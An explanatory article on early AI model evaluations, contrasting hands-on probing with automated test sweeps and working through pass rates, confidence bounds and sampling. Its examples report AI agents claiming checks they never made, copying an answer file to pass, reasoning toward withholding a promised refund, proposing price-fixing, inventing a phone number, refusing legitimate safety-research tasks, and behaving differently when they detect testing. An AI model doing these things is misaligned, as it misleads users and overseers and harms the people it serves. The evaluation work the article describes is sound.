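# Hands-on probing and automated test suites in the first assessment of a new AI model

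## What are hands-on probing and automated suites, and what is a first assessment for?

In the first assessment of a new AI model, evaluators test what the model can do and whether it behaves in worrying ways. This usually happens shortly before the model's release. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to answer written instructions and increasingly use software tools to carry out long tasks. The evaluators may be the developer's own staff, independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, or a government body. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025.

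Evaluators work in two basic ways. In hands-on probing, a person interacts freely with the model and chooses each step based on the last answer. An automated suite is a fixed collection of tasks that software gives to the model and scores without human involvement. A sweep is a single run of many such tests in parallel, meant to cover a lot quickly.

The time outside evaluators get with a model varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access ranging from none before release, to less than a week, to more than 20 business days, and notes that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, that its longest continuous grant of early access had lasted more than two weeks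 but no more than three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a longer norm of at least 20 business days for most systemic risks, according to the wording quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen). A 2026 US government order asks developers for up to 30 days, according to R&D World, but compliance is voluntary. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 at all before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

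A first assessment should reveal worrying abilities or habits while the developer can still do something about them, and show where to look harder. It does not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) disclaims any aim of designating a system as "safe" and leaves responsibility for the release with the developer.

### One automated test from start to finish

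UK AISI publishes *Inspect*, free software for building automated tests, which METR and Apollo Research both use. Its documentation includes an example based on the Sally-Anne test, which assesses whether a person can tell that someone else holds a false belief. Hannah and Noah are on a patio, and a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves. Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. Where will Hannah look for it? The answer is "pantry", because Hannah moved the sweater herself and so holds no false belief. The dataset stores the story as the input and the answer as the target. A component called the solver then puts the question to the model. In this example it adds an instruction to reason step by step, collects the answer and has the model criticise it. A scorer then compares the answer with the target. The scorer here is a language model, since the answer may be a whole paragraph.

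Tests of agents, meaning models that act over many steps with tools, have more parts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with set inputs and criteria for success. In one example, the model has to fix a login system that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The test begins with a clean copy of the code, so that nothing left over from an earlier attempt can affect the result. A scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it act in repeated steps, passes on the instructions. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or changing a line, and the scaffold carries it out. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of budget. Then a grader, the part that does the scoring, checks whether the system now rejects an empty password, and passes the attempt if it does.

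The grader should check the actual outcome rather than the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent finishes with the words "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

After a run, evaluators have a verdict and a transcript. The transcript, also called a log, is the full record of the run: the instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, and the tool calls and their results.

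A single attempt is weak evidence, because models answer differently from one run to the next. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and report a pass rate, the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. A reported figure can still mislead readers who don't check whether it measures passing every attempt or passing at least one. If a model passes a task 75% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing all of three attempts and about a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of passing at least one. Anthropic writes the first measure as pass^k and the second as pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass^k suits a product that has to work every time, while pass@k is closer to what matters if one success in many tries would do harm.

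A pass rate also needs a baseline, the result of earlier models or of people on the same tasks. A score of 40% might be alarming if skilled professionals score 35%, but disappointing if last year's model scored 60%. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute sets baselines by periodically running its suites on publicly available models and by recruiting experts or novices, depending on the risk. Human baselines involve awkward choices about how long people get, whether they may use the internet, and whether they are paid for doing well.

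Comparisons between models also depend on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, better tools or a larger budget. If evaluators spend a week on elicitation for one model and an afternoon on the next, the gap between the scores partly reflects that difference in effort. For the same reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats a score as a property of the model together with its setup. A model may finish a long job with a scaffold that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one.

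### Forms of hands-on probing

Hands-on probing can be fairly disciplined. UK AISI distinguishes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, the tester works through the well-defined steps of a scenario the team specified beforehand, such as a particular crime, and judges how much the model helps with each. In goal-based probing, the tester starts from an open aim, such as "make a lot of money", and explores how far the model can get towards it. Set steps make it easier to compare models or testers, while an open aim leaves room for the model to do something nobody thought to list.

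UK AISI classes both approaches as expert red teaming, in which specialists in fields such as biology or computer security spend time testing the model's abilities and protections. This takes much more human effort than an automated sweep and covers fewer areas. It also usually tests each scenario only once, so there is normally no pass rate to report. The institute places full expert red teaming in its highest tier of testing, well above quick automated runs.

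The terms for this kind of testing vary. OpenAI defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities and outputs. It includes attacks that other AI models generate, so a red-teaming result may have involved very little human conversation. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "subject-matter expert probing" as a separate kind of outside testing, in which experts try the model on real tasks from their own field and give structured input on what they saw.

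Developers have a looser version, often called a "vibe check", in which staff use the model and form an impression. Anthropic reports that teams building agents get surprisingly far with manual testing, daily use of their own product and intuition, and that its programming tool Claude Code began with roughly this kind of fast feedback. The approach tends to fail later, when users complain that the agent feels worse after a change and the team can only guess whether they are right.

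### What it can do, what it tends to do, and whether the safeguards hold

A first assessment has to answer three questions, and much confusion comes from evidence for one passing as evidence for another.

Capability is what the model can do at its best, when someone makes a real effort to elicit it. A failure is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, since a different prompt or tool might have worked. Refusals also hide ability, so UK AISI asks developers for a "helpful only" version of the model alongside the one the public will get, and for a way to switch safeguards off.

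Evaluators use the term propensity for what a model tends to do unasked, as distinct from what it is able to do. A model may be able to deceive a customer and never do so, or do so once in ten thousand conversations. UK AISI tested the propensities of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the work in the model's system card (the document that accompanies a release). Over three working days, the institute put the model in simulated situations inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. The institute found no instance of sabotage, but warned that the model might do it extremely rarely, or wait for a setting in which it was confident that nobody would catch it.

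Propensity tests have a further problem called evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. When Opus 4.6 was shown two conversations, one of them a test, it picked out the test 80% of the time. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, saw nothing egregious in its preliminary work on the model, but gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned the testing so often. A first assessment can be inconclusive, and it is respectable for evaluators to report that they don't know.

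A first assessment can test whether a model's safeguards hold. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that stand between a user and a harmful ability. The evaluator plays the adversary and has to test the protections that will actually be in place, so a version of the model with those protections removed is no use. In one of its earliest exercises, with the company Faculty AI, UK AISI found that users could immediately get past the safeguards of the models of the day with basic prompting. This finding did not establish how useful the abilities behind those safeguards were to a criminal.

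The same observation can count differently under each question. If a model refuses a task in a capability test, the result is roughly a missing measurement. In a safeguard test made of harmful requests, a refusal is a success. In a propensity test, the refusal may itself be the finding. According to Anthropic, UK AISI saw worryingly high refusal rates on a set of legitimate safety-research tasks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (60%), while Opus 4.6 refused 26%.

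Propensity is the least settled of the three. OpenAI's playbook sorts the claims an evaluation can support into capability, safeguards and comparison between models, and leaves propensity for later work in a footnote. It mentions a real difficulty, which is that a scaffold that lets a model work for longer may also change which unintended behaviours there are to find.

### One model through both methods

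Suppose an institute has five working days with Larch, an invented model, and already holds results for its predecessor.

On the first morning, a tester who trained as an accountant gives Larch a folder of invoices from a made-up charity and asks for a summary of the year's spending. The summary is good, but it ends by claiming that Larch checked every total against the bank statement, and the folder contains no bank statement. Larch apologises when she points this out. She tries again with a statement in a format that Larch can't open, and it makes the same false claim. When she rewords the request to remove any hint of checking, the claim disappears. By lunchtime, after about forty messages, she suspects that Larch reports checks it hasn't made when the user seems to expect them. She doesn't know how often this would happen in ordinary use, or whether the predecessor does it too.

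Meanwhile, a colleague starts a sweep of 400 tasks with five attempts at each. By the next day, Larch has passed 1,220 of 2,000 attempts, or 61%, compared with 48% for its predecessor on the same tasks with the same scaffold. But on a group of 20 tasks that involve repairing damaged spreadsheets, Larch has passed 3 of 100 attempts, compared with its predecessor's 57, and the scores don't show why. This drop is an anomaly, a result that departs from what the baseline, the task design or the other results would lead one to expect.

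The transcripts show that in most of the failed attempts, Larch finds the fault and then stops to ask permission before it overwrites the file. Nobody is there to answer, so the grader records a fail. In another part of the suite, Larch got a few of its passes by cheating. It came across a file of expected answers and copied them. Cheating, which evaluators also call reward hacking, means getting a passing score by a route the task was not meant to allow.

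Automated tests produce qualitative material as well as numbers, because every run leaves a transcript, and a sweep leaves far more transcripts than a tester could produce by hand. The colleague can't read 2,000 long transcripts in the days that remain, but he can use a scanner, which is a program or language model that searches transcripts for a defined pattern. The accountant has just given him a pattern to search for, a claim to have checked something with no matching tool call. If the scanner finds cases, the two of them can begin a targeted analysis, which is a narrow investigation into what causes one anomaly, how often it occurs and under what conditions. They might also delegate some of the conversation with the model to an auditing agent, an AI system that probes another model and reports what it finds.

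Something similar happened when Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, a capability test in which the model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.6 achieved the best result to date. But Anthropic reports that, in the transcripts, the model promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then reasoned its way towards not sending it, and proposed to competitors that they all charge the same prices. The model's instructions made its bank balance the sole measure of its success, and Anthropic was not certain how much of the behaviour came from that wording.

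## What can hands-on probing show, and how far can it be trusted?

People discovered the broken promise in the vending-machine test only because they read the transcripts. The test wasn't designed to check whether a model keeps its promises. Hands-on probing makes this kind of reading part of the test. The tester sees an odd answer as it arrives, changes one detail and tries again a minute later.

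The accountant who tested Larch worked this way. Someone could have written each of her requests as a test item in advance, but only if they had already suspected the problem.

People also react to qualities that no grader measures, such as tone. Some testers did so before OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. UK AISI says its automated capability tests don't mirror real-world use and advises against making strong claims based on them alone.

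Another advantage of probing is that a fresh question can't have leaked. Published test items end up in training data, either word for word or in close paraphrase, and a model may then score well from memory. Even without leaks, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, developers can train models to do well at any task specified precisely enough to be scored automatically. A tester who invents a new question largely avoids both problems. This protection weakens if she keeps reusing the question and disappears if she publishes it.

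Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made the best-known version of this argument in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They had early access to GPT-4 but didn't know what was in its training data, so they couldn't tell whether its answers on standard tests came from ability or memory. Instead, they gave it strange new tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a language meant for technical diagrams, and followed up on its answers. They compared the approach to psychology and conceded that it was subjective and informal. A more serious objection is that outsiders couldn't repeat the work, because the team had used an early version of the model that differed from the public one. It is also more serious that the paper presented chosen examples without saying how many attempts were behind them, and that Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. I think the examples were good evidence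 that GPT-4 could do surprising things, but poor evidence of how reliably it did them.

### Free and scripted testing of ordinary software

Software engineers have run controlled experiments on whether testers find more problems by exploring a program freely than by following a prepared list. In exploratory testing, the tester simultaneously learns about the program, designs tests and runs them. The usual alternative is to write test cases and their expected results in advance, then work through them.

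Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, describe an experiment from 2007 and their own repeat of it. In the first, 79 master's students in Helsinki looked for defects in the text editor jEdit. The researchers had planted about 25 defects in each of two sets of features, in addition to those already in the program. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one set freely and 90 minutes testing the other with test cases they had written. They found an average of 7.04 defects when testing freely and 6.37 with test cases. This difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.088, so a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good). But the students had also spent about seven hours writing the test cases, so that method took about 8.5 hours in total, compared with 1.5 for free testing.

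The repeat used 51 students and removed the time limit. Scripted testing found slightly more defects than free testing, 6.06 against 5.47, but the difference was again not statistically significant. Scripted testing still took much longer, at 19.5 hours against 4.6. Free testing also produced fewer false reports (1.84 per student against 2.90), which included duplicates, reports nobody could understand and defects that didn't exist.

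*An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) compared free testing with testing from written test cases. Its 70 testers included 24 working professionals. Both groups had 90 minutes in total, which for the scripted group included writing the test cases. Free testers found 8.34 defects on average and scripted testers found 1.83. The gap was especially wide for defects that appear only when three or more inputs combine, which free testers found 30 times and scripted testers twice. Much of the difference must come from the time the scripted group spent writing, so the experiment partly measures how much planning reduces testing when time is short. That is still relevant to an evaluator with five days of access.

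What testers already know may be part of the explanation. Chalmers' *Exploratory testing* summarises a study of 12 recorded sessions in which testers thought aloud as they worked. They used their knowledge to choose tests and to recognise failures, and they found some failures incidentally.

The analogy with AI models has serious limits. Both groups in these experiments tested by hand, so nobody compared a person with an automated suite. An evaluator can spend seven hours writing a test and then run it thousands of times on every future model, so the preparation time matters much less. A text editor usually does the same thing when given the same input, so a defect found once is easy to reproduce, whereas a language model may not repeat its failure on the second attempt. The researchers also had a list of known defects to count against, and nobody has such a list for a new model.

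The experiments support only the fairly modest conclusion that people without a script find roughly as much as people with one, and start finding it much sooner.

### Long tasks, few runs and close reading

Some questions about AI systems are too large for a chat or a short automated task. Kapoor and Kirgis belong to a group centred at Princeton that studies such questions through what it calls open-world evaluations. These are long, messy, realistic tasks that researchers run only a few times and then study in detail. Like ordinary probing, they depend on human judgement and small samples, but the agent works by itself for hours or days. A person may step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

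Automated tests can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. An agent that could complete a task may fail because a website shows it a puzzle meant to block bots. In hands-on probing, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, which is feasible for one run but not for five hundred.

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the coding easy because they wanted to test whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review. Two practice runs exposed faults in the setup. In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

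People had to intervene five times. Apple's rules or a software crash caused four of these interventions, and the fifth was the agent's fault because it had lost track of where to find credentials it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

The logs contained details that a pass mark would have hidden. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, even though it had asked for help with the credentials. It also found, unprompted, a cheaper way to check on the review, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

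The researchers had told the agent that this was an evaluation. They argue that this barely weakens a capability test, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whatever it believed at the time. I find this convincing for the app but much less so for the phone number. They had also told the agent that it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, and they accept that this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The run is therefore good evidence of what the agent can do, but it is hard to tell from it how the agent tends to behave.

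A second trial from the group tested research ability. Most automated tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, so they don't test whether it can choose what to investigate or notice that an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up or remember the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

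Both reviewers rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was fine. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The problem was their judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI review tools found fundamental problems, the agents mostly added caveats. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

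Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators what would happen. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who described likely failures expected an endless loop of technical errors, which didn't happen. This seems to me one of the better arguments for open-ended trials. People who study AI for a living misjudged where the agents would fail, so much of a test suite designed around their expectations would have tested for the wrong weakness.

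The two rejections are limited evidence because both reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it and saw nearly all the same failures, so a quirk of one setup is a less likely explanation. Still, there were only five runs, including two pilots. I think the result is strong evidence about what went wrong in these projects, but weak evidence that frontier models of the time couldn't do weeks-long, open-ended research. The team plans to try more papers and newer models.

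Small trials are also bad at ranking models, because two runs of one model may differ more than two models do. According to *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, an agent that spends much of a seven-hour run on a 37-piece shelter may have less time left to explore dungeons. A reader who saw only that run might conclude that the agent was bad at dungeons, and would need repeated runs to find out whether it was.

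### When nothing turns up

Suppose a tester has 50 conversations with a model and never sees it lie about its work. She needs a short calculation to work out how far this supports the claim that the model doesn't lie about its work.

Let p be the share of conversations in which the behaviour occurs. One conversation passes without it with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which seeing nothing would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

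p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30. For 50 conversations the bound is 5.8%, and for 5,000 it is 0.06%.

At the usual confidence level, the tester can rule out a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in ten, but not one that occurs in one in twenty. Finding no cases in her test is compatible with a rate of 5.8%, which would mean 58,000 cases in a million conversations.

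The table adds the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n, for two different rates.

| Independent conversations | Upper bound if nothing turns up | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour | Chance of seeing it if the tester's prompts raise its rate to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 1% | 40% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% | over 99.9% |
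| 5,000 | 0.06% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The row for 50 conversations shows the main argument for probing. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 ordinary conversations, 50 random ones will almost certainly miss it. A good tester instead chooses conversations where she suspects it is more likely. For example, if she suspects that the model lies when it can't open a file and the user plainly expects it to check the file, she creates that situation repeatedly. If this raises the rate to 5%, she has a 92% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 50 conversations. For a 95% chance, she needs 59 conversations of this kind, or 2,995 random ones.

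The same skill makes her count unreliable as an estimate of how common the behaviour is. If her prompts produce it 5% of the time, she will see it two or three times in 50 conversations, and a careless report would then say that the model lies about 5% of the time. The rate for ordinary users is 0.1%, fifty times lower. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know how much her prompts raised the rate. Arguments about a model's behaviour often go wrong because one person is reporting what a determined tester can produce and another is reporting what users normally meet, and both can be right.

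Estimating a failure rate for ordinary use requires conversations that resemble ordinary use. For misuse tests concerned with inexperienced people, UK AISI similarly suggests that evaluators could take prompts directly from recorded conversations between such people and AI systems. An expert's prompts can also make a model look more reliable than it is. Clear, complete instructions may never trigger a failure that vague instructions cause every day, and then even the 5.8% bound doesn't apply to the people who will use the model.

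The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, which they rarely are in probing. Suppose the 50 conversations test only ten ideas, each in five slightly different wordings, and all five wordings of an idea always give the same result. The tester then has ten pieces of evidence, and her upper bound rises from 5.8% to 26%. Forty messages in one long conversation are closer to one trial than to forty, because each answer depends on what came before.

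A single success has a similar weakness. If an agent completes a task on its only attempt, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 5%, because an agent that succeeds one time in twenty would still produce this result 5% of the time. The app trial therefore shows that the agent could publish an app, but not whether it would succeed again. That may be enough for an early warning, but not for someone who wants to rely on the agent.

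### How much depends on the person and the prompt

Researchers have recently begun to study the informal "vibe check". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had tested models this way. 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. The paper also examined 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums and video reviews.

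One definition of vibe-testing is that people personalize both what they ask a model and how they judge its answer. A beginner might ask for help with homework and value a patient explanation, while a professional might paste in faulty code from a large program and want a short fix. By this definition, two testers who disagree about a model may have run different tests.

To see how much this matters, the researchers automated it. They wrote descriptions of four kinds of programmer, had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as each programmer might ask them, and had other models judge pairs of answers from that programmer's point of view. A correct answer always beat an incorrect one, so personal taste only decided between answers that were equally correct.

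The rewriting sometimes reversed which model the judges preferred. Judging from the beginner's perspective, they preferred GPT-5.1 to a much smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, only 3% of the time on the original problems but 77% of the time on the beginner's versions. From the advanced developer's perspective, GPT-5.1's share fell from 91% to 58%. Neutral rewording had little effect (6% for the beginner and 93% for the advanced developer), so rewording alone doesn't explain the shifts. Itzhak and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 tends to give short answers by default, while the smaller model writes like a tutor. Presumably GPT-5.1 explained more when the prompt made clear that the user was a beginner.

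These figures may exaggerate the effect. The judges were language models, and although they agreed well with six human annotators on the original prompts, agreement on the personalised prompts was low and the sample was small, so some of the shift could reflect the judges' preferences. One pair of models, two sizes of Qwen3, hardly changed places. The study also covers only single answers to coding questions. Even so, the results are a good reason to ask who wrote the prompts before accepting anyone's impression of a model, including an expert's.

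An earlier method, VibeCheck, aims to identify which traits lead people to prefer one model over another. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026) treats a "vibe" as a scale on which two answers can differ, such as friendly to formal. A panel of language models decides which answer ranks higher on the scale. Over many pairs, the method calculates how well the scale separates the two models and how well it predicts which answer people preferred. VibeCheck was applied to conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It found that Llama-3-70B was more humorous than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, used more formatting and examples, and commented much less on ethics. People tended to prefer all of these traits.

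The models are old now, but the method lets an evaluator turn an impression into something others can check. Dunlap found that people tended to prefer responses with humour and expressive emotion in writing tasks, but to prefer responses without them in science and mathematics. A tester who spends her session on creative writing could therefore form an impression that would mislead an engineer.

### Making probing easier to check

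Testers are also poor judges of their own methods. In the 2007 software experiment, students rated scripted testing as more useful for finding defects, though they had found slightly fewer with it than with free testing. In the repeat, students' ratings leaned towards free testing, though they had found slightly fewer defects that way. In the first experiment, Itkonen and Mäntylä also found essentially no relationship between how useful each student thought free testing was and how many defects that student had found with it.

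Experts also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. A specialist who spends a day with a model and calls its advice "useful to a professional" is making much the same kind of judgement, usually without a second expert to judge the model independently.

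Testers are also drawn to a good story. A tester who suspects that a model is deceptive will write prompts that give it the chance to deceive, remember the answers that fit her suspicion, and perhaps stop once she has a striking example. Much of this makes her good at finding things, but it becomes a problem when others see only the striking example.

Software testers have long dealt with similar complaints, mainly by organising exploration into sessions. Afzal and colleagues describe a version in which each session has a time limit and a charter, a short statement of what to explore and why. Afterwards the tester goes through a written report with the person leading the work. For Larch, a charter might read, "Spend 90 minutes finding out when the model claims to have done work that it hasn't." The tester can still choose her next question based on the model's answers, and her colleagues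 can see afterwards which areas nobody has explored.

Session notes should include the exact prompts, the model's version and settings, and the attempts that produced nothing. People tend to leave out those attempts, but the n in the formula can't be counted without them. Students in both software experiments had trouble logging what they did while they explored, so it makes sense to have software save every conversation automatically. The tester can then write down why she tried something, which software can't record. For longer trials, Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people stepped in, and publishing the logs so that others can check the interpretation.

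Using several testers probably helps more than asking one tester to work longer. In the repeat of the software experiment, a student testing freely found 5.47 defects on average, but the 51 students together found 40 different ones across the two sets of features. The hours a student spent on free testing had almost no correlation (0.025) with the number of defects they found. These were students testing a text editor, so the numbers won't transfer to AI models. But Afzal and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that combining testers exposes more defects than combining techniques. For an AI model, it seems sensible to choose testers with different backgrounds and have them work separately before comparing notes, so that they aren't all influenced by the first person's theory.

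Repeating the prompt is the easiest remedy, and testers can do it on the spot. When the accountant sees Larch's false claim, she can send the same request in 20 new conversations before she tells anyone. If the claim appears in eight of them, its estimated rate for that prompt is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. If it never appears again, the claim may be rare, or something earlier in her first conversation may have caused it. She can replay that conversation from the start to find out which.

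## How is a fast automated sweep run, and how precise are its scores?

Sending one prompt 20 times gives a rate for that prompt. A sweep extends this to hundreds of tasks, and evaluators have to settle most of its design before they see any answers.

Evaluators start with a risk model, an account of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. They then look for tests that measure the abilities involved in that harm. If the worry is that a model might help a lone criminal break into computer networks, the suite needs security tasks of varying difficulty, and a general knowledge quiz adds little.

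*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union share testing methods. It mainly covers question-and-answer tests, but most of its advice applies to agents too. It advises evaluators to write down what each test should measure, read some of the items, and avoid tests on which all the strong models score near the top. It also warns that teams that decide to automate tend to test whatever software can score easily, which may not be what they wanted to know.

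Next, the team fixes the model's settings. These include the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, and the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make answers fully repeatable. The team also records whether safeguards are on and which company is serving the model, since the same model may perform noticeably better on one company's service than on another's.

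The team then runs a small pilot, because a broken tool can look like a weak model. If Larch fails all five pilot tasks because nobody installed the spreadsheet software, the team can fix this in minutes. Discovering the problem after 2,000 attempts could use up one of the five days. NAAIMES also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean the evaluators' copy of the model is badly configured.

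For the full run, UK AISI uses Inspect together with a good deal of less visible infrastructure. UK AISI described this infrastructure in its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, which has five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework itself.
- Isolate contains the code that models write and run, with stricter containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies that serve the models, and lets the institute audit calls and control costs.
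- Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
- Scale provides supercomputers for hosting the largest models whose weights are public.

With UK AISI's Inspect, a researcher can run the same test on another company's model by changing the model's name in one command. A companion library holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect runs many attempts in parallel. Researchers can adjust how many, since model companies limit the rate of requests and too many attempts at once can overload a local computer.

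Sweeps of agents can be expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The average was less than $2 per run, but running one frontier model on a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829.

Finally, the graders score the attempts and the team compares the results with its baselines. The team keeps the full logs, including any grader model's reasoning, and records the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. Without these records, nobody can later tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

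### How far off a pass rate can be

If Larch passes 50 of 100 tasks, its score is 50%, but another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a pass rate p over n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 40% to 60%.

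The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty of both. If each model is tested on a separate set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 7 points, which gives a margin of about 14 points.

| Tasks per model | Margin for one score near 50% | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | ±28 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
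| 400 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. Scores near 0% or 100% have smaller margins, but the formula fails at exactly 0% or 100%. If a model passes none of 100 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. The bound for zero observed events, about 3/n, is appropriate here, and it allows a true pass rate of up to 3%.

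Giving both models the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose Larch passes 55 of 100 tasks and its predecessor passes 45, with one attempt at each task. If the models had separate sets of tasks, the 10-point lead would be within the 14-point margin. But suppose they had the same tasks, and both models passed 40 and both failed another 40. Those 80 tasks don't help separate the models. Of the other 20, Larch alone passed 15 and its predecessor alone passed 5.

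If b is the number of tasks that only Larch passed and c is the number that only its predecessor passed, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With b = 15, c = 5 and n = 100, this standard error is 4.4 points. Larch's lead is now 10 points, give or take 8.5, which is fairly good evidence that it is better at tasks of this kind. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because it removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 50 tasks, and pairing would give almost no benefit.

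### Why five attempts at one task aren't five tasks

Larch attempted each of the sweep's 400 tasks five times and passed 61% of the 2,000 attempts. Putting n = 2,000 into the first formula gives a margin of about 2 points. That margin is too small if the team wants to know how Larch would do on other tasks of the same kind.

In the extreme case, Larch either always passes a task or always fails it. The last four attempts at each task then add no information, and the margin is the one for 400 tasks, about 5 points. Real results usually lie somewhere in between. With n tasks and k attempts at each, the squared standard error is

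B/n + W/(nk)

where B measures how much the true pass rate varies from task to task, and W measures the average variation between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second part. More tasks shrink both.

Repeats still show whether a model passes a task reliably or by luck, and they narrow the margin if the team cares only about these 400 tasks. The choice doesn't affect Larch's main result. Its 13-point lead over its predecessor is about twice the 7-point margin, even when that margin is calculated for 400 tasks with no benefit from pairing.

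Different tasks can also overlap, as reworded prompts do in hands-on probing, for example when 20 questions concern the same damaged database. Hierarchical models account for this by grouping attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They pull each task's estimate towards its group's average, most strongly when the task has few attempts. Passing a task on its only attempt is therefore not taken to mean that the AI model would always pass it. UK AISI's *HiBayES* provides software for this kind of analysis.

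Ignoring these levels can make models appear to differ when they don't. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored them gave biased estimates in both of its set-ups, one with questions and answers and one with agents. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that results from repeated evaluations often vary more than any of the simple formulas allow, especially with agents. A margin from the simple formula is therefore best read as a minimum.

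### Stopping early

Running every task the same number of times wastes effort on scores that are already clear. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect and determines during a sweep when to stop collecting data. For each task and each group of tasks, it tracks a credible interval, the range in which the true score probably lies given the data and the statistical model.

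The sweep can stop early if the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 points from end to end, or if the interval has stopped shrinking, so that further attempts would add little. Otherwise, the sweep runs to its planned end.

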